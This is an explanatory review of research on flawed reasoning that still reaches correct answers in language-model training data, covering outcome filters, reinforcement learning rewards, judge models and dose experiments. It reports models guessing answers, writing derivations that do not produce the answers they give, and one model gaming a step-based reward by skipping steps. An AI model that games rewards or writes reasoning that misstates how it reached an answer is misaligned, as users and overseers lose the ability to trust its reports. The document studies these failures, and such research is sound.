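# How much flawed but successful reasoning in training data is tolerable

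## What flawed but successful reasoning is, and how its dose is measured

Large language models usually write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Developers train them on large collections of such reasoning, much of it written by other models, and often decide what to include by checking only the final answer. A solution can pass this check even if its reasoning is flawed. A small number of experiments measure how much of this flawed but successful reasoning a training set can contain before the resulting model performs worse.

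A bakery bakes 6 trays of 8 rolls and sells 18 rolls. How many remain? One solution calculates 6 × 8 = 48 and 48 − 18 = 30, while another calculates 6 × 8 = 42 and 42 − 12 = 30. The writer of the second solution confused 6 × 8 with 6 × 7, which made the total six too low, then misread 18 as 12, which cancelled the error. A program that compares only final answers accepts both solutions.

A trace is the written steps a model produces before its answer or, for an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a code editor), the record of the steps it took. A flawed but successful trace contains invalid, unjustified or improper steps but still ends in an outcome that passes the correctness check. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, call such a solution a "false positive". Their annotators looked for skipped steps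 that leave the answer unjustified, logical errors such as a misapplied theorem, miscalculations (which other errors may offset) and misread concepts. They could ignore small slips that did not affect the answer, so whether a solution counts as flawed still depends on how strict the annotator is.

Real cases can be harder to spot than the bakery example. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) includes one from Gemma-2-27B, an openly available model. The task was to count the four-course programmes a student could choose from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, if each had to include English and at least one mathematics course. The model correctly counted 3 programmes with both Algebra and Geometry. It then counted 3 more with "Algebra and another math course" and 3 more with "Geometry and another math course", for a total of 9. Only two of the courses are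 mathematics, so both later cases repeat the first. The answer is still correct because the model also left out the six programmes with exactly one mathematics course, which offset the six repeats.

### How these traces enter training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of an existing model to imitate given examples token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a problem *x* and a solution with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training lowers this quantity:

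loss = − Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

In words: at each position, take the probability the model gives to the token that really comes next, and penalise the model for giving it too little. Nothing in the sum refers to truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "42" a probability of 0.02 after "6 × 8 =", and gives the final "30" a probability of 0.9. The first token adds 3.9 to the loss and the second 0.1. Training therefore pushes hardest on the mistake, because the mistake is what the model did not expect. (A model that fine-tunes on its own solutions gets a gentler push, since its own mistakes were likely to begin with.)

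Training a model on solutions from another model, usually a stronger one, is called distillation, and the model being trained is the student. Either way, someone has to choose which solutions to use. An easy method is an outcome filter, which keeps a sampled solution if its final answer matches the known one or its program passes the tests, without checking the reasoning.

The practice of keeping model-written solutions because their answers are right goes back to *STaR* (2022), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for every problem in a dataset. They kept the rationales whose answers were correct, fine-tuned the original model on them, used the improved model to write the next batch, and repeated. The resulting model scored 68.8% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions,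 compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned to give answers directly. They stated the assumption behind the method, that rationales leading to correct answers are better than rationales leading to wrong ones.

That assumption is probably right on average, but Zelikman and colleagues also reported where it fails. On a question with five choices, a guess is right about 20% of the time, whatever the reasoning. When they sampled at a higher "temperature" (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common), many more solutions reached right answers by wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working then gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. This is an early report of the harm, but they did not vary the amount of bad reasoning, so it does not show what dose causes it. They left open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning.

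STaR had a second source of doubtful traces. For problems the model got wrong, the researchers supplied the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale, and then deleted the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided. Adding this step, which they called rationalization, raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. More recent evidence is less favorable. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) took 935 traces that models had written with the answer in view and split them by whether the answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning. Fine-tuning on each group separately showed that most of the damage came from the rationalized traces, those where the answer appeared early. The split also partly tracks problem difficulty, which makes the comparison somewhat less clear.

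Outcome filters are still standard. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the common recipe, rejection sampling fine-tuning, as sampling several solutions per problem and keeping only those with correct final answers. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) presents a sampling method that keeps every trace its answer-checker accepts, and acknowledges that acceptance does not show that every step is valid.

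Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) builds the same check into training. The model samples solutions, and an automatic check of the outcome decides the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, sets the reward at a fixed positive number for a verified answer and zero otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trains its reasoning model with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct solution scores about +1.7, whether its reasoning is valid or it reached the answer by luck. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that every token in a response receives the same reward, so the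 flawed steps in a correct solution get as much credit as the good ones.

DeepSeek researchers Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the correct answer through "flawed logic or fortunate errors". They trained a separate model to grade whole proofs rather than only final answers.

SFT trains the model to copy whatever traces the dataset contains. In RLVR the model writes its own traces, so flawed reasoning persists only as long as the model keeps producing it and getting rewarded for it.

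### Four combinations of trace and answer

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) label each training example with two digits, one for the trace and one for the answer, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. The bakery problem illustrates all four combinations.

| Trace | Answer | Example | Outcome filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6 × 8 = 48; 48 − 18 = 30. Answer: 30 | Keeps it |
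| Wrong | Right | 6 × 8 = 42; 42 − 12 = 30. Answer: 30 | Keeps it |
| Right | Wrong | 6 × 8 = 48; 48 − 18 = 30. Answer: 28 | Discards it |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 × 8 = 42; 42 − 18 = 24. Answer: 24 | Discards it |

Flawed but successful reasoning is a wrong trace that reaches the right answer. A good deal of the literature studies traces with wrong answers, whether the reasoning is sound or flawed. Those experiments bear only indirectly on how much flawed but successful reasoning is tolerable, because an outcome filter would remove such traces. Chandra and colleagues, for instance, mixed thoroughly flawed solutions into a training set, but those solutions also had wrong answers.

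Even when researchers study flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer, they often build their examples by hand. Misra and colleagues introduce an error into a correct trace, carry it through to the end, and then replace the resulting wrong answer with the correct one. In the bakery example, the trace would read "6 × 8 = 42; 42 − 18 = 24. Answer: 30." The steps lead to 24 rather than reaching 30 by luck, so the stated answer contradicts them. A student that imitates this learns to give an answer its steps did not produce, which may differ from what it would learn from errors that cancel out.

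### Validity, faithfulness and usefulness

People use "good reasoning" for at least three properties of a trace, and an experiment on one of them does not settle the others.

A reasoning trace is valid if its written steps correctly derive the answer to the problem posed. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, ask that each step be correct under the rules of its domain and that all the steps be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic or replaying an agent's tool calls, to judgements of plausibility. But a step with correct arithmetic can still be invalid if it uses the wrong quantity. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, test for this with computer-generated word problems, for which the quantities each step should use are known. In one of their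 examples, two different quantities both equal 21, so a step that uses the wrong one gets the right number but correctly fails the check. Their checker ignores which operation joins two quantities, so it occasionally passes a trace whose answer is wrong.

A reasoning trace is faithful if its written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A trace can be faithful but invalid, as the second bakery solution is if the model really did use 42 and 12 to reach 30. It can also be valid but unfaithful, for example when a model recalls 30 from memory and then writes out the textbook steps. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer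 changes.

Usefulness is whether producing the trace helps the model get the answer right. It is the least intuitive of the three because a trace can be useful without being a derivation of anything. Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model on traces with the tokens in the first 30% of sentences scrambled. On the longest problems in its training range, the model answered 75% correctly, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace, yet none of its traces passed the validity check. Some of the intermediate text evidently carried useful information even though no reader could follow it as an argument.

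### Three harms and how to detect them

Most experiments measure harm as lower accuracy, by marking the model's answers to problems it has not seen. This can miss damage if the problems resemble those in training, because a model may score as well as before on them but worse out of distribution, on longer or harder problems. Some papers also allow several attempts, which can hide damage by giving the model more chances to succeed by luck. Misra and colleagues, for example, mainly report "pass@2", which counts a problem as solved if either of two attempts succeeds.

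Another harm is learned confabulation, a trained habit of writing plausible reasoning that does not support the answer it accompanies. Accuracy tests cannot detect it because, like outcome filters, they check only the final answer. The most direct evidence comes from comparing how often correct answers have invalid traces in a model trained on flawed traces and in one trained on clean traces. Without that comparison, an invalid trace may be an ordinary slip rather than a sign of a habit.

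In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) offer two ways to assess reasoning when no mechanical checker exists. First, they cut the trace off after each token, force an answer, and measure how much the probability of the model's final answer differs from its probability with the full trace. If it barely differs even at the early cuts, the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning. Second, they delete the answer from the trace and ask another model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. If the two attempts disagree, the trace alone did not determine the answer. They applied both measures to a 3-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR on 40 tasks. Training raised accuracy overall, but scores fell on 19 tasks by the first measure and on 17 by the second.

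A low score on the first measure can be misleading, because a model may not need reasoning for an easy task. A high score on the second does not prove that the reasoning is valid. Yu and colleagues call this measure permissive because a trace can point to an answer and still omit necessary steps.

The remaining harm is that a model may express its uncertainty less honestly. If it has imitated many confident derivations with broken steps, it might learn to sound sure even when it is uncertain. The test is calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

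### Three ways to state a dose

Most experiments measure the dose as the share of training examples that are flawed. Misra and colleagues corrupt 10% to 100% of 6,913 traces, in steps of 10 points. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) sets the share with a parameter α, the probability that a training example opens with flawed steps, though its purpose is to teach models to recover from errors.

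A dose can also be the share of bad steps or tokens within each example. If every step is corrupted in 100 of 1,000 ten-step solutions, 10% of examples and 10% of steps are bad. If one step is corrupted in every solution, the step dose is still 10%, but the example dose is 100%. The nominal dose can also differ from the actual one. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled only whole sentences, so their "10%" condition destroyed 21% of the tokens and their "75%" condition destroyed 61%.

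The last option is to count the flawed examples. Fifty cheating solutions are 10% of a set of 500 and 0.1% of a set of 50,000. The percentage should predict the damage if it comes from diluting good data, but the count may predict it better if a few demonstrations are enough to teach a habit. Neither figure measures how bad the flaws are. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models are robust to large amounts of isolated miscalculation but very sensitive to small amounts of error that corrupts every later step. In arithmetic, an outcome filter probably removes most errors that spread this way, since they usually make the final answer wrong, but it removes far fewer on multiple-choice questions.

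### The trouble with replacing clean examples

Most dose experiments use a replacement design, which holds the size of the training set fixed and swaps clean examples for flawed ones. This keeps the amount of training equal, but a fall in accuracy could come from either the added flawed data or the loss of clean data.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model trained on 1,000 clean examples scores 60%. The experimenter replaces 300 of them with flawed ones and the score drops to 54%. To separate the effect of adding flawed examples from the effect of removing clean ones, the experimenter also trains a control model on the remaining 700 clean examples alone. If the control also scores 54%, the flawed examples had no effect, and the loss of clean examples explains the whole six-point drop. If it scores 58%, the flawed examples account for four of the six points. If it scores 50%,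 the flawed examples helped, though less than the clean examples they replaced.

At the same number of passes through the data, the control's 700 examples give the model 30% fewer updates than 1,000 would, so a careful experimenter would also run the control with the number of updates matched. Alternatively, the experimenter can keep all 1,000 clean examples and add flawed ones, which leaves the clean data unchanged but lengthens the training.

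The confound grows with the dose because corrupting more traces leaves fewer clean ones. When Misra and colleagues corrupt 90% of their 6,913 traces, about 690 clean ones remain. At 100% none remain, so the fair comparison is with the model before any fine-tuning. Of their 361 fine-tuning configurations on this dataset, 360 include corrupted traces and one is a clean baseline at full size. None uses only the clean traces left after corruption.

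That omission also matters in practice. A developer who suspects that 300 of 1,000 kept solutions are flawed can rarely find 300 clean replacements, and so usually chooses between training on all 1,000 and paying for a stricter filter that leaves 700. The replacement design does not compare those two options.

### Why hard problems raise the dose

In real pipelines nobody sets the dose. It follows from how often the model solves a problem properly and how often it gets lucky. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, put this in a formula. Let α now be the chance that a sampled solution is genuinely correct, and ε the chance that a solution which is not passes the check anyway. If every genuine solution passes, Bayes' rule gives the flawed share of what the filter keeps:

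flawed share = (1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε]

The following numbers are invented. Let ε be 5% throughout, and sample 1,000 solutions to each of three problems.

| Problem | Valid solutions | Invalid solutions | Invalid but accepted | Total kept | Flawed share of kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (α = 80%) | 800 | 200 | 10 | 810 | 1% |
| Middling (α = 20%) | 200 | 800 | 40 | 240 | 17% |
| Hard (α = 2%) | 20 | 980 | 49 | 69 | 71% |

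The check is equally good in every row. The flawed share climbs because valid solutions become rare and lucky ones do not.

Hard problems can have a larger flawed share even when their answers are harder to guess, as they often are. If ε is cut to 0.5% for the hard problem alone, about 5 of its 25 kept solutions are still flawed, or 20%, against 1% for the easy problem. Guessing is easier in five-way multiple choice, and with ε at 20%, the flawed share on the hard problem is 91%. When Rao and colleagues had people check accepted solutions, the flawed share rose in the predicted direction, from 28% on easy problems to 49% on hard ones.

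The dose also depends on how a developer selects among the accepted solutions. If the developer pools every accepted solution from the easy and the hard problem, 59 of 879 are flawed, about 7%. With the same model, problems and filter, the expected share is 36% if the developer keeps one accepted solution per problem, chosen at random, as Chandra and colleagues did when they built their datasets. The share rises because the easy problem no longer fills most of the set with valid solutions, and the hard problem, whose accepted solutions are more often flawed, supplies half of it.

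## How often right answers in mathematics rest on wrong reasoning

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives an early estimate of how much flawed reasoning gets through a filter that checks only final answers. The paper introduced Minerva, a family of Google language models with extra training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The researchers read by hand the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 random problems from MATH, a collection of school mathematics problems in five difficulty levels. About 8% of the model's right answers rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning, ranging from under 5% at the easiest level to 30% at the hardest.

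The samples are small, with at most 20 right answers per level. The 8% is also low partly because it weights each level by how often the model succeeded, so the hardest problems count for less. Lewkowycz and colleagues separately estimated that, on problems where only one of 256 attempts reached the right answer, 30% of those attempts used flawed reasoning.

### How a wrong argument reaches the right answer

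*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, by human labels, 152 of a model's 403 right answers (38%) rested on flawed reasoning. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The researchers collected 680 solutions, four to each of 170 problems from MATH and three sets of competition problems (AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench). Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning reached right answers. Four PhD students then checked the solutions, revised the list and discarded five problems, mostly because they could not judge the solutions confidently.

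| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero; the solution turns out to be *x* = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the right answer after a confused derivation that does not lead to it | 21 |
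| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, as it happens to be in the case asked about | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The counts add up to 131 rather than 152. They also combine flaws that differ greatly in seriousness. Plenty of competent people would forget to check for zero, and a model that copied the habit would usually still reach the right answer.

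One of the more serious cases involves a process *P*, which reflects a point in the *x*-axis, moves it up 2 units, and reflects it in the *y*-axis. After six rounds of *P*, a point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model worked backwards but treated each of the three moves inside *P* as a full round. Its six steps went through (7, −1), (7, −3), (7, 3), (−7, 3) and (−7, 1) to (−7, −1), so it undid *P* twice instead of six times.

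The answer is still right, because undoing two rounds gives the same result as undoing six. *P* turns (*x*, *y*) into (−*x*, 2 − *y*), and a second round turns that back into (*x*, *y*), so any even number of rounds leaves the point where it started. The model's reasoning showed no sign of using this fact. If the question had specified four rounds, the model's method would have given (−7, 3), while the right answer would still have been (−7, −1).

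In a miracle step, a solution jumps to the right answer without deriving it. In an example from the instructions Mang and colleagues gave their judge model, a solution derives *x* = −827 from a wrong equation, then gives the right answer, *x* = 73, on the next line. To find out where such answers come from, they made the model that wrote the solutions answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the dataset. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different random guesses would include it about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems where its solutions had miracle steps, against 63% where they had other flaws. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model memorised some answers during its original training, though they acknowledge that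 this evidence is only correlational.

### Rates in newer and larger models

Mang and colleagues' annotators also labelled solutions from a second version of the model, trained with a different reward. Across both versions, 14% of solutions with right answers on MATH were flawed, compared with 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench. The MATH figure is higher than Minerva's 8%, but that could be because the annotators were stricter.

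Other models show similar rates. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-32B to check right answers from three models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B marked the reasoning behind 20% to 40% of them as flawed. On AIME, Wang and colleagues found a significantly higher rate in general-purpose models than in models specialised for mathematics, because the general models skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

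Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which their small model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, 4 with flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning lay behind 8 of 27 correct answers for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini, whose solutions were so terse that annotators sometimes struggled to assess them. The rates on ordinary problems are probably lower, since these problems were selected because they had produced flawed solutions.

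In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues published a larger survey of a related behaviour they call "solution hacking", which means reaching the right answer by a shortcut, such as guessing and checking, instead of the step the problem was meant to test. For example, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that this salt is 81% thallium, but never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out.

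Ren and colleagues detect hacks with a panel of three models: Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The judges see the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. They identify the steps the argument depends on and decide whether the solution derives them or substitutes a search, a guess or an assertion. The majority verdict stands, but no model judges its own work, so when one of the three wrote the solution, the other two must agree. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, and the team used 180 to refine the judges' instructions and 120 to test the panel.

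The survey used competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

| Model | Answers correct | Correct answers judged hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
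| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

The two weakest models have the highest rates, but accuracy is otherwise a poor guide. GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly and still had more than twice Gemini's rate. Difficulty matters a great deal. Among the strongest current models of each family, the panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 16.1% on competition problems and 26.3% on Humanity's Last Exam. (These three figures include shortcuts that led to wrong answers.)

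Some of the hacks are valid reasoning. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied nearby primes until it found a set that matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it skips the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. Training on that solution seems unlikely to harm a model. Ren and colleagues' hack rates therefore measure something different from Mang and colleagues' 38%.

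### How far to trust a model that grades reasoning

People can read a few hundred solutions, but a training run produces far more, so most large-scale figures rely on a model to judge the reasoning. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Pro's judgments with those of their annotators on 859 solutions with right answers. Gemini caught 295 of the 304 solutions the annotators marked as flawed, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 they considered sound. The annotators agreed with 98% of its "sound" verdicts, which is the precision Mang and colleagues report, but disagreed with about a quarter of its "flawed" verdicts.

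False alarms do the most damage where real flaws are rare. On MATH, the annotators found no real flaw in 50 of the 94 solutions Gemini flagged. Relying on Gemini alone would have put the flawed share at 30%, about twice the human figure of 14%. A developer who used Gemini to clean a dataset of easy problems would throw out more good solutions than bad ones.

Ren and colleagues' panel, by contrast, errs more often by missing hacks. It missed 40 of 103 hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. Judges do worst when spotting a hack requires redoing the specialist work. One model's solution included a claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. An earlier version of the judge accepted it, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

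Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the judge's misses outnumbered its false alarms. This is plausible but not certain. A judge with these error rates would overstate any true rate below about 30%, since there would be many more clean solutions to flag by mistake. But the judge's error rates on ordinary solutions are probably different, because the labelled set deliberately included extra suspicious ones. When Ren and colleagues corrected an earlier, single-model judge's estimates for this sampling, the rates rose in all three subjects.

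The choice of judge can matter as much as the model being judged. On one shared sample of 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4% as flawed, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. Small judges, the only kind practical to run throughout training, tend to be too harsh. When Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on human-labelled solutions, it caught 97.9% of the flawed ones, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Small judges like this one often flagged solutions over trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions. Qwen3-32B, which produced their 20% to 40% estimate, did better. It caught 90.8% of the flawed solutions, and 85.1% of the solutions it flagged were flawed.

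Researchers can also look for lucky answers without having a judge read the solutions. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) cuts a correct solution off after 90% of its reasoning and has the model finish it again. If the model often reaches a different answer, the reasoning had not settled the question and the original answer was partly a guess. This was a particular problem with short correct solutions. The test would not catch a memorised answer, though, because the model would probably produce it again.

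### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Mang and colleagues trained their second version of the model with a rubric reward. For each training problem, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme that any valid method could satisfy. In the sample scheme for proving that a quadrilateral is a square, showing that all four sides are equal does not earn full marks, because a rhombus has equal sides too. Gemini then scored a large set of solutions against these schemes, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to imitate its scores. During reinforcement learning, that model's score out of 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1, replaced the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

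Each model had 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt had both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The model trained on answers alone solved 26.7% of problems, and the rubric-trained model solved 62.6%. Ordinary accuracy over the same number of attempts, which ignores the reasoning, was 31.2 points higher for the first model and 21.3 points higher for the second, which implies that it rose from about 58% to 84% with rubric training. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50.

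The human labels show a smaller change in reasoning quality. With four attempts per problem, the answer-trained model produced 251 right answers with sound reasoning and 152 with flawed reasoning, while the rubric-trained model produced 304 and 153. The flawed share fell only from 38% to 33%, because rubric training added sound solutions without reducing the number of flawed ones. The 71% figure also leaves out every solution that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. This probably makes the rubric-trained model look better than it is, since it had learned to earn high scores.

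However, the remaining flaws were often milder. On the reflection problem, the rubric-trained model proved that two rounds of *P* cancel out and correctly concluded that the point had not moved. It then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary final check, so the solution still counted as flawed. Irrelevant errors of this kind rose from 67 to 118 as the model wrote longer solutions.

It is hard to say how much of the gain came from no longer rewarding flawed reasoning, because the rubric also gives partial credit to promising attempts with wrong answers and supplies information about each problem from a much stronger model. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the rubric format from that of the strength of the model behind it.

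Ding and colleagues made a smaller change, in which a sound solution with the right answer scores 1, a flawed one with the right answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1. Training reinforces solutions that score above their group's average, so whether it reinforces flawed ones depends on the other solutions in the group. Suppose a group of eight contains 1 sound, 2 flawed and 5 wrong solutions. The average is −0.5, so training reinforces the flawed ones. If a later group contains 5 sound, 2 flawed and 1 wrong, the average is +0.5 and training discourages the flawed ones.

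With this reward, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 42.4% on AIME 2024 and 33.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.9% and 29.5% when only answers were rewarded. A 7-billion-parameter model did better the earlier training switched to discouraging flawed solutions. It scored 32.1 with no penalty and 34.6, 36.8 and 39.6 with progressively earlier switches. In an initial trial, a model trained to treat flawed solutions as wrong from the start also ended ahead of answer-only training, though it improved more slowly at first. Early on, when the model can rarely solve a problem properly, it seems to learn something even from lucky answers.

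Flawed reasoning was harder to reduce on multiple-choice questions. People checked 20 right answers from each model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found flawed reasoning in 10 after answer-only training and in 7 after the new method.

Rewarding reasoning also creates new ways to hack the reward. Ding and colleagues tried a reward based on the share of steps before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest, even though skipping steps was one of the flaws they were trying to remove.

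### Does the flawed share do harm?

A model that learns from its own right answers determines how much flawed reasoning it trains on. Ding and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers, and found that about 30% of its right answers rested on flawed reasoning throughout training, even as accuracy rose. The model's reasoning could still have improved overall. If accuracy rose from a hypothetical 20% to 60% and 30% of right answers always had flawed reasoning, right answers with sound reasoning would rise from 14% to 42% of all attempts, and those with flawed reasoning from 6% to 18%.

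*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding only the final answer still encourages sound reasoning. Its measure counts a problem as solved only if some attempt reaches the right answer through reasoning that a judge model accepts. This removes the lucky successes that inflate models' scores before reinforcement learning. The theoretical argument covers only the training problems and does not guarantee that the improvement carries over to new ones.

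Ding and colleagues' results show that discouraging flawed solutions works better than rewarding them. They do not show that rewarding flawed solutions is worse than leaving them out, which is the choice someone makes when filtering a fine-tuning dataset. Filtering removes examples the model would copy but, unlike a penalty, doesn't give it examples of what to avoid.

Flawed reasoning can also be a sign that the model cannot learn to solve a problem. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that small models solved less than 10% of the time before training. The models improved steadily on some, but stayed below 10% on others despite occasionally getting them right and receiving a reward. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind right answers and gave lower marks on the problems that stayed below 10%, and these marks barely improved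 during training. In one of these solutions, the model found the volume of a three-dimensional region by taking an eighth of the area of a square. But the gap between the two groups of problems remained when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on distilled correct solutions instead, so the model's own bad reasoning was probably not the main obstacle.

Ren and colleagues suspect that outcome rewards cause the shortcut habit. Guessing and checking sometimes earns a reward and giving up never does, so a model trained this way should learn to guess. They present this as a conjecture and have not tested it with a training experiment. Their comparison of successive models does not clearly support it. On a shared set of problems, the hack rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, before rising to 35.2% in Opus 4.8. The comparison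 does not refute the conjecture either, because developers change many things between versions.

The damage is more obvious when the accepted outcome is wrong. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on coding problems, some with tests so weak that incorrect programs could pass. Partway through training, accuracy on properly tested problems suddenly dropped. In mathematics, a solution accepted despite flawed reasoning still ends in the right answer, so the same proportion of flawed solutions may not do the same damage.

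## Grade-school mathematics with 10% to 100% of the reasoning corrupted

Misra and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring how much flawed but successful reasoning is tolerable. They corrupted 10% to 100% of the worked solutions in a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fine-tuned a small model on each version, and then gave every model the same reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the corrupted solutions lowered accuracy steeply, but reinforcement learning recovered almost all of the loss.

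The model, OLMo-2-1B, has 1 billion parameters and comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' training data. The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 word problems that each take a few steps of arithmetic. Before the experiment, the model answered 22% of the problems correctly on its first attempt. GSM8K's solutions mark calculations in a fixed notation, so a program can find an equation, alter it and recompute whatever follows. The program could not handle solutions that skip steps, so only 6,913 of the 7,473 training problems were usable.

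### Errors copied from a real model

Earlier researchers had corrupted traces artificially, for example by replacing numbers with random digits. Misra and colleagues wanted mistakes that a model really makes. To get them, they taught OLMo-2-1B the layout of a solution with 50 tiny examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on clean problems and stopped while its solutions were readable but often wrong. After reading 30 wrong solutions, they defined six types of error. Two of the researchers then sorted 601 wrong solutions by hand, and 93.5% fitted at least one type.

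They illustrate the types with a problem about a class in which two-thirds of the students have brown eyes. Half of the brown-eyed students have black hair, and 6 students have both. In the correct solution, there are 6 × 2 = 12 brown-eyed students and 12 × 3/2 = 18 students in total.

| Error type | Corrupted working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation: gets the arithmetic wrong | 6 × 2 = 10.41722; 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 | 15.626 |
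| Hallucination: invents a number | 8 × 2 = 16; 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 24 |
| Operator: multiplies instead of dividing, for example | 6 × 2 = 12; 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
| Operand: uses a real number in the wrong place | 6 × 2 = 12; 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72; 72 × 3/2 = 108 | 108 |
| Forgotten step | 6 × 2 = 12; 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

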